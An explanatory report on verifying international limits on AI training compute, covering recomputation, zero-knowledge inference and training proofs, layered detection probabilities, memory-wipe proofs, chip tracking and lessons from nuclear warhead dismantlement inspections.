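The calculation has to remain confidential, and the paper offers three ways to do it:

- The Prover recomputes the output inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls.
- The Verifier recomputes it inside an enclosure that the Prover controls.
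- The Prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the Verifier that the calculation is correct without revealing the secret data behind it.

With either enclosure, one side runs the computers and the other controls what can get in or out. The zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared room, but it requires much more computing.

The paper discusses possible attacks and sketches a plan for a prototype, so it is not yet known how low the limit could be in a working cluster. The right limit also depends on what the cheat wants to get out. A set of model weights may fill many gigabytes, but the finding that one training method works better than another could fit into a few bits. Limiting the output would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but would do much less to stop secret experiments.

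The limit also applies only to the links that the Verifier monitors. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep other signals, such as radio or power-line fluctuations, below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. A steady leak of one kilobit per second would total 324 megabytes in 30 days.

### FlashProve: proving which model answered

Zero-knowledge proofs became more practical for large models in November 2026, when Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve. It is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A customer could then find out whether the provider had secretly used a cheaper model. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could become one of several tools for verifying compliance with rules on the pace of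 AI development.

The provider starts by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. For each answer, it can then produce a proof that the weights behind this commitment generated the answer's tokens. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without a GPU or a copy of the model.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) says that the work of proving an answer depends on the number of active parameters, not the total, which is one reason the system is fast.

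Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these measurements:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving answers on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
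| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Proving an answer takes 72 times the GPU time of generating it, so proving every answer from the 10,000 chips in the example would take about 720,000 more chips. Proving a random sample would take far fewer. In June, Cankaya estimated what a sampled audit would require, based on the speed of an older system, zkLLM, which could produce about 108 proofs per GPU per day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If 100 GPUs from a fleet of 200,000 were set aside for proofs, a day without a failed proof would rule out a forbidden share above 0.028% with 95% confidence.

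At FlashProve's speed, a single GPU could produce about 9,300 proofs per day, nearly as many as Cankaya expected from 100 GPUs. Part of the difference is due to FlashProve running on a newer chip and covering half as many tokens per proof. Even so, the computation needed for proofs is no longer a strong argument against using them for random checks on short requests.

### What Anthropic verified and what remains

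The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a dishonest provider has almost no chance of passing with a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

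FlashProve includes two programs for checking proofs. The slower one is written in Lean, which is used to prove that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster one is written in C++ for everyday use. Both programs gave the same result on every test proof.

The formal checking doesn't cover the whole system. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic warned that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the working code may not match exactly, so people still need to compare them by hand. The program that creates the proofs hasn't been formally checked. If the checking program is sound, a bug in the proving program shouldn't make a false proof pass, but it could still leak the secrets the proof is meant to protect, which would matter as much to a Prover in a treaty as cheating does to the Verifier.

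Razzaq notes that FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. The contract in the earlier example could easily be longer. If inspectors could check only short requests, an operator might put forbidden work into long ones, and the assumption that the Verifier can select any record would fail. Constantin (2026) describes the release as "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

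Rounding causes difficulties here too. Cankaya explains that zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded fractions. A proof can imitate the chip's arithmetic, but in June Cankaya considered it an open problem to reproduce the exact order of the chip's additions inside a proof. If the proved answer can differ slightly from the one the chip sent, the Verifier again has to decide how much mismatch to tolerate.

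### Proving a training run

Training is harder to prove, because a single run may involve millions of steps across thousands of chips. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes checking a random selection of steps. The developer would first publish fingerprints of its data, starting weights and model design. During the run, the GPUs would add fingerprints of their intermediate results, and taps would record traffic between servers. If an auditor later chose a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that the results matched the fingerprints.

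The taps are essential because, without them, every fingerprint would come from the developer. Using only its own software, the developer could invent a consistent set for what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call "phantom computations". The proof assumes that the fingerprints describe work the cluster really did, so it could pass while the monitored chips were doing something else.

The method requires training to be exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this added 1.6% to 8.2% to the running time for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Some ways of splitting a larger model across chips would currently add much more. For a $100 million training run, they estimate that the method would cost the developer an extra $2–10 million in total, not counting the proofs themselves.

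Nobody has built this system, and its designers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, and the taps would miss traffic between chips in the same server.

### An honest answer from a chip that is also doing something else

A proof that a particular model produced an answer doesn't show that the hardware did nothing else. FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has answered, and can do so on a different GPU. The proof identifies the weights, but not which chip used them, how long it took or what other programs ran. The operator could prove every answer it sent out and still train a forbidden model between requests.

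According to Razzaq, one use Anthropic suggests for the proofs is letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. Regulators would need to combine the proofs with other evidence to do this. The tap's records could link each answer to a pod and a time, and the Verifier could then estimate how many chip-hours the proven answers should have taken.

That estimate depends on how fast the chips can run. Suppose each chip can generate 1,000 tokens per second, but the operator declares a maximum of 950 and serves customers at that rate. All the answers are genuine, every proof passes, and the declared work appears to fill the month. Yet 5% of each chip's time is free, or 360,000 chip-hours across the data centre. Recomputing the answers would not reveal this, because it would confirm the same tokens. The Verifier would have to measure the chips' true speed on that model, with an error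 well below 5%.

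## How the parts combine, and where a violation can pass between them

An operator who understates the speed of its chips can pass every check on its answers and still keep 360,000 chip-hours for forbidden work. A power sensor might catch this, because chips that train between requests draw a different current, but it might fail if the operator had corrupted the reference recording. The Verifier needs to know the chance that some part of the system will catch this breach, or whichever other breach the operator tries instead. No single component test measures that chance, and the results of several tests must be combined carefully.

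### Why the scores cannot be averaged

Suppose the Verifier has three separate checks on the declared chips in the example data centre, each with an 80% chance of catching a consequential breach. It also searches for undeclared sites, with a 30% chance of finding one. An operator who trains on the declared chips has to get past all three checks, but at an undeclared site it has to get past only the search. The average of the four probabilities, 67.5%, is therefore not the chance of catching the operator in either case.

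Each complete way of committing the violation is a path. If a path crosses several independent checks, the violation goes unnoticed only when all of them miss it. If check *i* catches the violation with probability *d*ᵢ, the chance of detection on that path is

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *d*ₙ).

For three checks at 80%, this is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. But the operator chooses the path, so the detection probability for the whole system is the lowest one available:

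*D* = min(*d*ₐ, *d*ᵦ, …),

where each term is the chance of detection on one path. With 99.2% on the declared chips and 30% at an undeclared site, *D* is 30%. If the Verifier improved all three checks on the declared chips to 90%, detection on that path would rise to 99.9%, and *D* would still be 30%.

Baker and colleagues use the same weakest-part reasoning but note two exceptions. An operator might accept a higher risk of detection if the safest path is too expensive, or it might split the violation between paths. In the example, the operator could take 180,000 chip-hours from declared chips and another 180,000 from an undeclared site, and a check designed to detect 360,000 might miss both.

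Their remedy is to halve the threshold for each of the two searches. They divide both searches again, which makes four, so the same logic would reduce the threshold to a quarter. That is 90,000 chip-hours, or 125 chips running all month, and few of the instruments tested so far could reliably detect so little. But splitting can also raise the operator's risk, because it gives the Verifier two chances to detect the violation. An operator that starts with a 30% risk of detection ends up with 36% if each half carries a 20% risk, but with 19% if each half carries only 10%.

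Each of the Verifier's checks works only if inventory, capture, transport, evaluation and decision all succeed. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole check works 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Using a 99.9% reliable detector for the evaluation step raises this only to 81%.

### When several layers fail at once

The 99.2% figure assumes that the three checks fail independently. Suppose instead that one contractor installed all the equipment, and that in 10% of cases a mistake by the contractor disables all three checks. Detection falls to

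0.9 × 99.2% ≈ 89%.

The chance of missing a breach has risen from 0.8% to nearly 11%. More checks from the same contractor would barely help, because they can never raise the chance of catching a breach above 90%.

Testing the three checks separately would not reveal this weakness. If each check catches 80% of attacks, the combination could catch anywhere from 80%, if all three miss the same attacks, to 100%, if no attack gets past all three. The individual scores alone therefore guarantee only 80%.

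The 10% figure also assumes that the shared failure happens by accident. An adversary who knows about the shared weakness can try to cause the failure every time. If the operator can bribe the contractor to disable all three checks, that becomes another path, and the chance of detecting it is the chance that someone discovers the bribe. If that chance is 25%, *D* falls to 25%, and the operator no longer needs an undeclared site.

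### Six layers, and what they might share

Baker and colleagues build redundancy into every path by grouping mechanisms into layers. A full layer has to deal with four kinds of cheating: false descriptions of declared work, declared work that breaks the rule, undeclared work on known chips, and undeclared chips. In principle, then, each layer could verify compliance by itself, and three layers would give a Verifier three chances to detect any kind of cheating.

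In July 2025 they identified six layers, which they called "largely independent". The right-hand column below lists weak points that their descriptions suggest.

| Layer | How it would work | What could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | A compromised chip designer, factory or signing key |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | A compromised supplier or installer, or a fault in the computers that analyse the data |
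| Analogue sensors | Inspectors rerun samples of declared work and use power or other readings to check that it accounts for the chips' activity | The same supplier, installer or computers, or an error in the rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | The same group, if its members can lie convincingly |
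| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, computers and communications | Strong counterintelligence around the same group |

The case for independence is strongest between the three technical layers and the three that depend on people, because a hidden flaw in a chip doesn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation. People can also expose attacks on the equipment. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, and several would have to approve it. A whistleblower programme can therefore raise the chance of discovering a bribed contractor as well as the training itself.

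Taps and sensors are less independent of each other, because both might send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis. An attacker who compromised those computers could defeat both. The sensor layer also needs recomputation, because a power meter can't show whether the operator described its work truthfully. Kimpson and colleagues' limit on hidden work rests on the formal assumption that the declared computation ran and that someone has checked this by other means. If recomputation approves a false log, inspectors will compare accurate power readings with the wrong total.

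The technical layers may also depend on the same list of chips. The two off-chip layers would deal with undeclared sites by tracking chips from the factory or by putting servers in tamper-proof enclosures that refuse forbidden work. The on-chip layer would build a similar lock into the chip. But Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier would first have to find the factories, and perhaps the older data centres whose chips have no lock. They therefore consider the on-chip lock only partly redundant with the other layers. A factory missing from the Verifier's records could supply chips without a lock, tracking history or sensors.

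Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same people, so a small group that the operator had vetted and kept under surveillance could defeat both. Large AI projects have involved many more people. The credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 name 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini name 1,254, probably not counting the staff who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that the protection that comes from needing so many people will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

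A Verifier can reduce shared failures by using devices from several suppliers, as in the proposal to install three guarantee processors. Cankaya takes a similar precaution in the MIRI design by never relying on seals or signing keys alone to defend against counterfeits and tampering.

### Three tolerable gaps that add up

A combination of parts can also fail when every part works as intended. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, 2026) analyses a set of measures that governments could add to existing data centres at short notice. Its numbers are rough because Clymer spent about a week on the question and wrote the analysis for others in the field.

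The measures rely on training usually needing much more communication than inference. Engineers would disconnect the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and limit each rack to about 100 kilobytes a second. Text inference could continue at that speed. Clymer calculates that it would use about 20 kilobytes a second for a rack of 100 H100s, based on Google processing about 480 trillion tokens a month on chips equivalent to roughly 3 million H100s. The limit would stop ordinary training because a 10-gigabyte set of gradients would take about 28 hours to leave a rack, and a large run may need thousands of such exchanges. Inspectors would also recompute a sample of the outputs to confirm that they came from the declared model.

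Each measure leaves a small gap. Clymer assumes that a developer might hide about 5% of its compute, partly because past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets were off by a median of about 15%, and chips should be easier to count. Recomputation prototypes tolerate mismatches in about 1% of output. The bandwidth limit has to leave enough capacity for customers' requests and answers.

Reinforcement learning could use all three, because most of its computing goes into generating practice answers. The monitored chips could generate these answers while a small hidden site updated the weights. Selected answers would reach the hidden site within the tolerated mismatches, and updated weights would return over the remaining bandwidth. The developer would need to control the serving software and have access to undeclared chips.

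This attack breaks the assumption that a useful training run must send large amounts of data between the monitored chips. Clymer concludes from published results on smaller parts of the problem that training might continue at close to its previous efficiency, but nobody has run the complete scheme. If the argument is right, inspectors could test the chip count, the recomputation and the bandwidth limiter separately, find that each works as specified, and still approve a system that hardly slows training.

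### Any one of three thresholds

Clymer proposes three thresholds and thinks that, with current algorithms, meeting any one of them would probably slow training substantially:

- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the computation on the monitored chips.
- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They reduce covert capacity, the share of output that could carry hidden data, to below 0.01%.

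The 95% figure comes from the assumed size of the hidden site. If the developer already has 5% of its compute hidden, another 5% on monitored chips would add little to what it could do with the hidden compute alone. But with 5% hidden and 5% of the remainder unexplained, nearly 10% of the developer's total compute could go to forbidden work.

A lower estimate of hidden compute would make this threshold stricter. *additional research for plan a*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an estimate from Plan A, a policy proposal for an international AI deal. Its designers estimate with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. They assume that the US carries out the plan competently and that China starts a year before the deal. If a developer could hide only 1% of its compute, the same reasoning would require inspectors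 to account for 99% of the work on monitored chips.

Memory wipes would interrupt the delivery of updated weights. Clymer supposes that a developer has split its model into parts of about 3 gigabytes, each small enough for one rack. At 100 kilobytes a second, one part takes more than eight hours to arrive, so a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it was complete. For a part to arrive within a minute, it could be no larger than about 6 megabytes, and the developer would have to divide a 100-gigabyte model into something like 20,000 independent parts. Clymer knows of no near-frontier model that anyone has split so finely without losing performance, and isn't sure it is possible.

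A covert capacity of 0.01% would let the hidden site receive only one practice answer in 10,000. In one published experiment that Clymer cites, reinforcement learning began to get worse when researchers kept one answer in 16, so the true limit could lie anywhere in a wide range. The existing 1% tolerance, which allows one answer in 100, is already past the point where that decline began. Clymer expects the developer could cope with 1% by choosing the most informative answers, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The 0.01% threshold is best read as a cautious target.

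All three thresholds depend on how people train models today. Clymer guesses that developing algorithms to get around them would take at least a year, but possibly much less if AI did the research. Better compression could shrink the updates, and groups of chips could train longer between exchanges. Developers could also learn a lot from thousands of small experiments, each on a single rack, and send out only the results. Apart from the requirement to account for 95% of the computation, the thresholds would do little to prevent that.

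When first writing the analysis, Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds, and it was an open question whether anyone could build one quickly. In a later edit, after more thought and conversations, Clymer considered the measures feasible at short notice and expected prototypes of some within a few months. Recomputation and "proof of memory", which checks that declared work fills nearly all of the chips' memory, seemed the most workable. The edit includes no new measurements, but other researchers have published some.

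### Accounting for the work and matching the answers

To reach the 95% threshold, Clymer suggests rerunning a sample of declared requests, measuring the chip-hours or memory they need, and comparing the total with the data centre's capacity. Power readings alone are not enough to reach the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues found that even when the Verifier can also rerun the declared work at a known clock speed and apply further restrictions, up to 5.9% of capacity could remain unexplained, slightly more than the 5% the threshold allows. They also note that "proof of useful work" schemes establish only a minimum amount of declared work and don't show what else the chips did.

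Another approach is to give the chips tasks and measure how they respond. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) combines four such tests. One uses puzzles that need many parallel calculations, and another uses a calculation whose steps have to run in order. A third measures the speed of large matrix multiplications, and the fourth checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory or somewhere slower. The tests don't require trusted firmware or the manufacturer's usage counters. They produce statistical signs of how busy a GPU is, which falls well short of accounting for 95% of a month's work. Kimpson and colleagues object to this kind of challenge because it runs on hardware that the operator controls.

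Recomputation has come closer to its threshold. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested several families of language models on standard, unmodified software. Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the set-up and batch size stayed the same. Two chips of the same type, rented from different companies, also gave identical results. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, whose answers varied because one software routine added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Switching to another routine removed the variation.

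If an agreement permitted only repeatable configurations, inspectors would not have to tolerate any rounding errors. This would close the gap Clymer worries about most, at least for data hidden in those errors. It wouldn't stop anyone from hiding data in the timing of messages or sending it by another route.

In Cankaya's experiments, the number of requests in a batch could affect the answer to a given request, but the content of the other requests never did. An exact match when rerunning one answer can therefore support the claim that a batch contained 32 requests, but it can't show what the other 31 were. Cankaya lists unreported batch elements among the ways to hide work. To rule them out, the Verifier has to match every place in the batch to a request in the log, then check the log against the traffic on the tap.

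### Clearing memory and proving it

Memory wipes are the furthest from their threshold. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments at Amodo with proof of secure erasure, in which the machine has to fill its memory with values that the Verifier can check, leaving no room for anything else.

The Verifier sends a short starting number, from which the machine calculates an enormous set of values. Each value depends on earlier ones:

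*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ)),

where *L*(*n*) is the value for memory location *n*, *H* is a hash function, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the earlier locations that it depends on. The Verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each reply. If the machine had kept a secret model, some of the values would be missing, and it would have to recalculate them before the deadline.

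The test works only if the machine can't rebuild a missing value before the deadline. This requires *q* < *γ*, where *q* is the number of hashes the machine can compute in that time and *γ* is the smallest number it needs to rebuild the value. Amodo's processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so with a deadline of one millisecond, *q* was 40,900. The engineers set *γ* to 65,536.

This security takes a lot of extra calculation, because the machine computes many values only as intermediate steps. In one version, it had to calculate about 2,000 values for every one it stored, and filling 130 gibibytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made filling it much faster. From measurements on a server with H200 GPUs, samdorey estimates that filling a compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes.

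Disks are much slower to wipe. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over a full wipe. At that rate, wiping the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Amodo plans to test writing to several disks at once, and is considering data centres that keep disks separate from the computing trays.

Even without disks, a wipe takes 43 minutes, which is too long to repeat every few minutes. If the chips worked for five minutes between wipes, they would be available only about 10% of the time. Starting a wipe every eight hours would take up only 9% of their time, but at 100 kilobytes a second, about 2.6 gigabytes could arrive between wipes, nearly enough for one of Clymer's 3-gigabyte parts. Lowering the bandwidth limit would help only a little, because ordinary text inference already needs about a fifth of it.

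A wipe also has to be almost complete. In a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, a 1-gigabyte model would fit in 0.005% of the chips' memory. samdorey expects that a minimal operating system could keep the part that can't be wiped below one gibibyte, but the drivers that run the GPUs still need work. In an early test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the method cleared more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes. The machine also has to wipe everything at once, or the operator could move data between devices ahead of the wipe. Network switches have memory too, so the Verifier needs a complete list of devices that can store data.

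### Chips the Verifier does not know about

None of these measures covers a chip missing from the inventory. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, with inspections to confirm where they are and who owns them. Chips already in use would be harder to track, since inspectors would have to reconstruct their histories.

A registration rule also needs a minimum size, or it would cover ordinary computers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concerns a proposed agreement that would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sites that are each below such a threshold could together exceed a limit on training.

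MIRI's first countermeasure was to tighten the definition so that a cluster also has to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this change made a secret run cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, so both figures could change as training methods improve.

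The other countermeasures make a large secret network hard to keep secret:

- **Chip tracking.** Governments would locate most existing AI chips when the agreement began and track them from then on, leaving few available for hidden sites.
- **Challenge inspections.** Inspectors could visit random or suspicious sites at a party's request. Evidence at one site might lead them to the others.
- **Whistleblowers.** MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. The agreement would reward and protect people who reported it.
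- **Financial records.** Buying and running so many machines takes a lot of money, which the operator would have to disguise. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and note that forging the documents is harder when employees might report it.

Evading one of these checks may also make a developer more likely to be caught by another. For example, a developer could build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have the experience to build one, and employees of those companies could reveal it.

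MIRI thinks these methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, in large part because of the size of the workforce. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be about 63%, compared with 1% for ten people. But a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely, so their decisions would not be independent. The government might also control the auditors and decide which buildings inspectors could enter. That would weaken three of the four countermeasures at once and leave the Verifier relying mainly on chip records from outside the country and on its own intelligence agencies.

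Even if only a small percentage of chips are hidden, that can be a large number. According to *additional research for plan a*, Plan A's median estimate, before accounting for the chance of detection, is that China could divert the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the chips in the example data centre were H100s, the diverted compute would equal 150 such data centres, none of them on the Verifier's list.

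## What nuclear arms control learned about trusting inspection equipment

For chips on the Verifier's list, most methods rely on a device in the Prover's building, such as a coil, a network tap or a sealed room of computers. The Prover has to trust that the device won't reveal the Prover's secrets, and the Verifier has to trust what the device reports. Nuclear arms control has the same problem, and researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1990s. They have built many detectors that measure correctly, but none that rival states have accepted for inspecting real warheads.

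### A detector that sees too much

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors a sealed container. The inspectors need to know that the warhead is inside, because the country could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. Nuclear materials give off gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector outside the container can reveal a great deal about its contents. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that these measurements would also reveal information about the weapon's design, which every nuclear state keeps secret. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) ask whether a country can convince someone that an object is a nuclear weapon without giving away anything else.

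Past nuclear treaties mostly avoided the question of how to trust inspection equipment. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) says that agreements between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers, partly on the assumption that these were a reliable proxy for a state's ability to strike. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed only simple neutron counts. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) notes that inspectors used these counts mainly to confirm that an object contained no nuclear material. An AI treaty could similarly count chips without checking what they compute, but it would verify much less.

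The usual proposal for inspecting warheads directly is an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that takes the sensitive measurement, compares it with an agreed standard, and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. The standard may be a list of attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or a template, which is a recording of a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. They might choose that warhead at random from deployed missiles. A false template would undermine the inspection, just as a false reference recording would undermine Kimpson's power monitor.

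### Certification and authentication

An information barrier moves the problem of trust from the warhead to the barrier itself. In the nuclear literature, the country that owns the weapon is called the host and corresponds to the Prover, while the inspecting country corresponds to the Verifier. The two countries need to establish different things about the barrier, and the field has a name for each process.

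Certification is how the host becomes satisfied that the device leaks no secrets, whether on purpose or through a malfunction, and that it is safe to operate near a nuclear weapon. Authentication is how the inspectors become satisfied that the result comes from a true measurement and that the host has no hidden way to change it. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) traces about thirty years of work on the two tasks, including US expert groups that began meeting in 1999 and 2000.

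A successful laboratory test settles neither question. Even a detector that correctly sorts 1,000 real components from 1,000 dummies might contain a switch that turns the light green when it receives a particular 32-bit signal. There are about 4.3 billion such signals, so a million random tests would have only a 0.02% chance of finding the right one. The detector might also store every measurement in a memory chip that the inspectors later take home.

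The two tasks also conflict. The inspectors would like to take the detector apart after using it, to check that nobody has altered it, but the host would object because the detector has just measured a secret object. Kütt and Glaser require a viable system to be one that the host allows to measure classified items and that gives the inspectors high confidence in the results. They wrote in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, no system had met both requirements.

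### From arrival to verdict in Norway

In June 2009, Norway and the United Kingdom tried out a complete inspection (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). They swapped roles, partly to reduce the risk of spreading weapons knowledge. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the host, a fictional nuclear power called Torland. The UK played the inspectors, from a fictional non-nuclear state called Luvania. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that works on verification, observed the project.

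Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to follow one of them through the process. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The inspectors had visited six months earlier to learn the layout and agree on what they could do.

When they returned, the inspectors showed identification, handed over their phones and watches, and went through a metal-detector search. In the secure area, they could write only in numbered notepads, which the host collected and read. Guards and staff escorted them, and shrouds covered sensitive objects. The host supplied all the equipment used there, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

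Before dismantlement began, the teams swept the area with gamma and neutron monitors to look for hidden sources, then put seals on the inside of the rooms. The inspectors had added glitter in an adhesive to each seal, giving it a random pattern they could photograph and compare later. From then on, the teams checked everything that entered or left, except sealed containers that the host declared to hold the bomb or its parts.

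The dismantlement took several days. At agreed stages, the information barrier measured the container that was supposed to hold the pit, the bomb's nuclear component. A green light meant the declared material was present. The inspectors then checked that the other containers held nothing radioactive before letting them go. The pit went into a secured store each night and into a monitored one at the end.

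The barrier confirmed the material all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, and the host was satisfied that it had protected its secrets.

### Problems that the detector test could not reveal

The exercise also exposed weaknesses unrelated to the detector. The host had too few staff to both escort the inspectors and help with the inspection. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered its staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The host had assumed that somebody would watch every measurement, so inspectors could have learned secrets even if the information barrier had worked perfectly.

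Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The shrouds protected the host's secrets but weakened the inspectors' evidence, because they could also have hidden a radioactive source or a shielded container for removing nuclear material. The inspectors couldn't seal some of the shrouds shut because they covered tools that the host needed for the dismantlement.

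The most basic gap, which the two governments call the initialisation problem, was that the inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb to begin with. The barrier could confirm the type of material in the container, but a host could have started with a dummy containing the right material, received four green lights, and dismantled the dummy under an unbroken chain of custody. The inspectors asked for documents about the bomb's history, but Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that these had limited value without supporting measurements.

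The teams also acted out certification and authentication rather than performing them, so the inspectors' confidence depended on assuming that the host's equipment worked as claimed. The working paper identifies several moments when the host might have diverted material or staged a deception, but describes no attempt to do so. The exercise showed that the steps could fit together when both sides cooperated, but it did not measure how often inspectors would catch a host trying to cheat.

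Both teams reported high confidence despite what they called obvious weaknesses, and relations became friendlier over the week. They suggested that the field should find a way to measure confidence. Later research under the UK–Norway Initiative included confidence in verification as a topic of its own, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence could also easily disappear in a separate US–UK exercise in 2010 and 2011. Participants' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for counting how many deceptions they catch.

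### Hundreds of seals, most of them quick to defeat

Compute verification would also use seals on racks, sensors and cable ducts. The UK–Norway teams thought that their commercial seals might be adequate for a short time, but that a state could exploit any weakness over a longer period. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had already found that many seals provide little protection even for an hour.

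Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the team had defeated every seal it examined in an early round of tests. The attacks took between three seconds and two hours and averaged four minutes. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) then reported on another 198 seals. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs, about 19% of which had some role in nuclear safeguards. The median attack took 43 seconds.

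The attacks required physical access to the seal. They showed that an intact seal does not prove the container has stayed closed, so an inspector could accept contents that someone had changed. More expensive seals were only slightly harder to defeat. In the early round, an extra dollar in price added less than a second to the average defeat time.

Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, concludes that every seal can be defeated and that manufacturers and users greatly overestimate how hard theirs are to defeat. The best choice depends on the adversary, the container and the training of the people who use the seal. Seals can still be useful, because an operator who must also avoid cameras and guards has a harder job than a skilled tester working alone with a seal. But a seal's laboratory rating is weak evidence of how it would perform over several years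 in the Prover's building.

### Where the claim about electronics comes from

Cameras and guards can protect a device from later tampering, but they can't reveal a flaw that someone built into it. Cankaya uses the nuclear record to argue against trying to build a complex chip that rival states could both trust, and quotes one review as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

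Cankaya links to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), a research paper that proposes a new inspection method, not a review of the field. The method protects the warhead's secrets without electronics or software, so Kemp and colleagues had a reason to stress the weaknesses of electronic systems. The quoted claim concerns only proof that no flaw exists, and leaves open whether inspection can make a flaw less likely.

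Other research supports the claim. Kowitt and colleagues say that current techniques can't rule out undeclared circuits among the millions of transistors in a digital measuring system. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, say the main difficulty is still building an information barrier that inspectors can authenticate. These groups also have alternatives to promote, but they largely agree on the problem even though their alternatives differ.

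One response has been to make the electronics simpler. Kütt and Glaser review earlier information barriers and find that most relied on fairly complex hardware or software; one ran a version of Windows XP. They built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. It has little capacity to run hidden functions. The processor also dates from the 1970s, so it is unlikely that someone planted a flaw in it to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. The prototype compares gamma-ray measurements with a template and can detect subtle differences in two to three minutes.

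Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed digital processors. Their device fires neutrons at an object and counts the ones that pass through. Neutrons with different energies arrive at different times, and each isotope absorbs particular energies, so counts in agreed time windows provide evidence of which isotopes are present. The inspectors see only those counts. They don't know the thickness of a foil placed in the beam, which keeps them from working out the object's composition, but they can still compare the object with a trusted reference.

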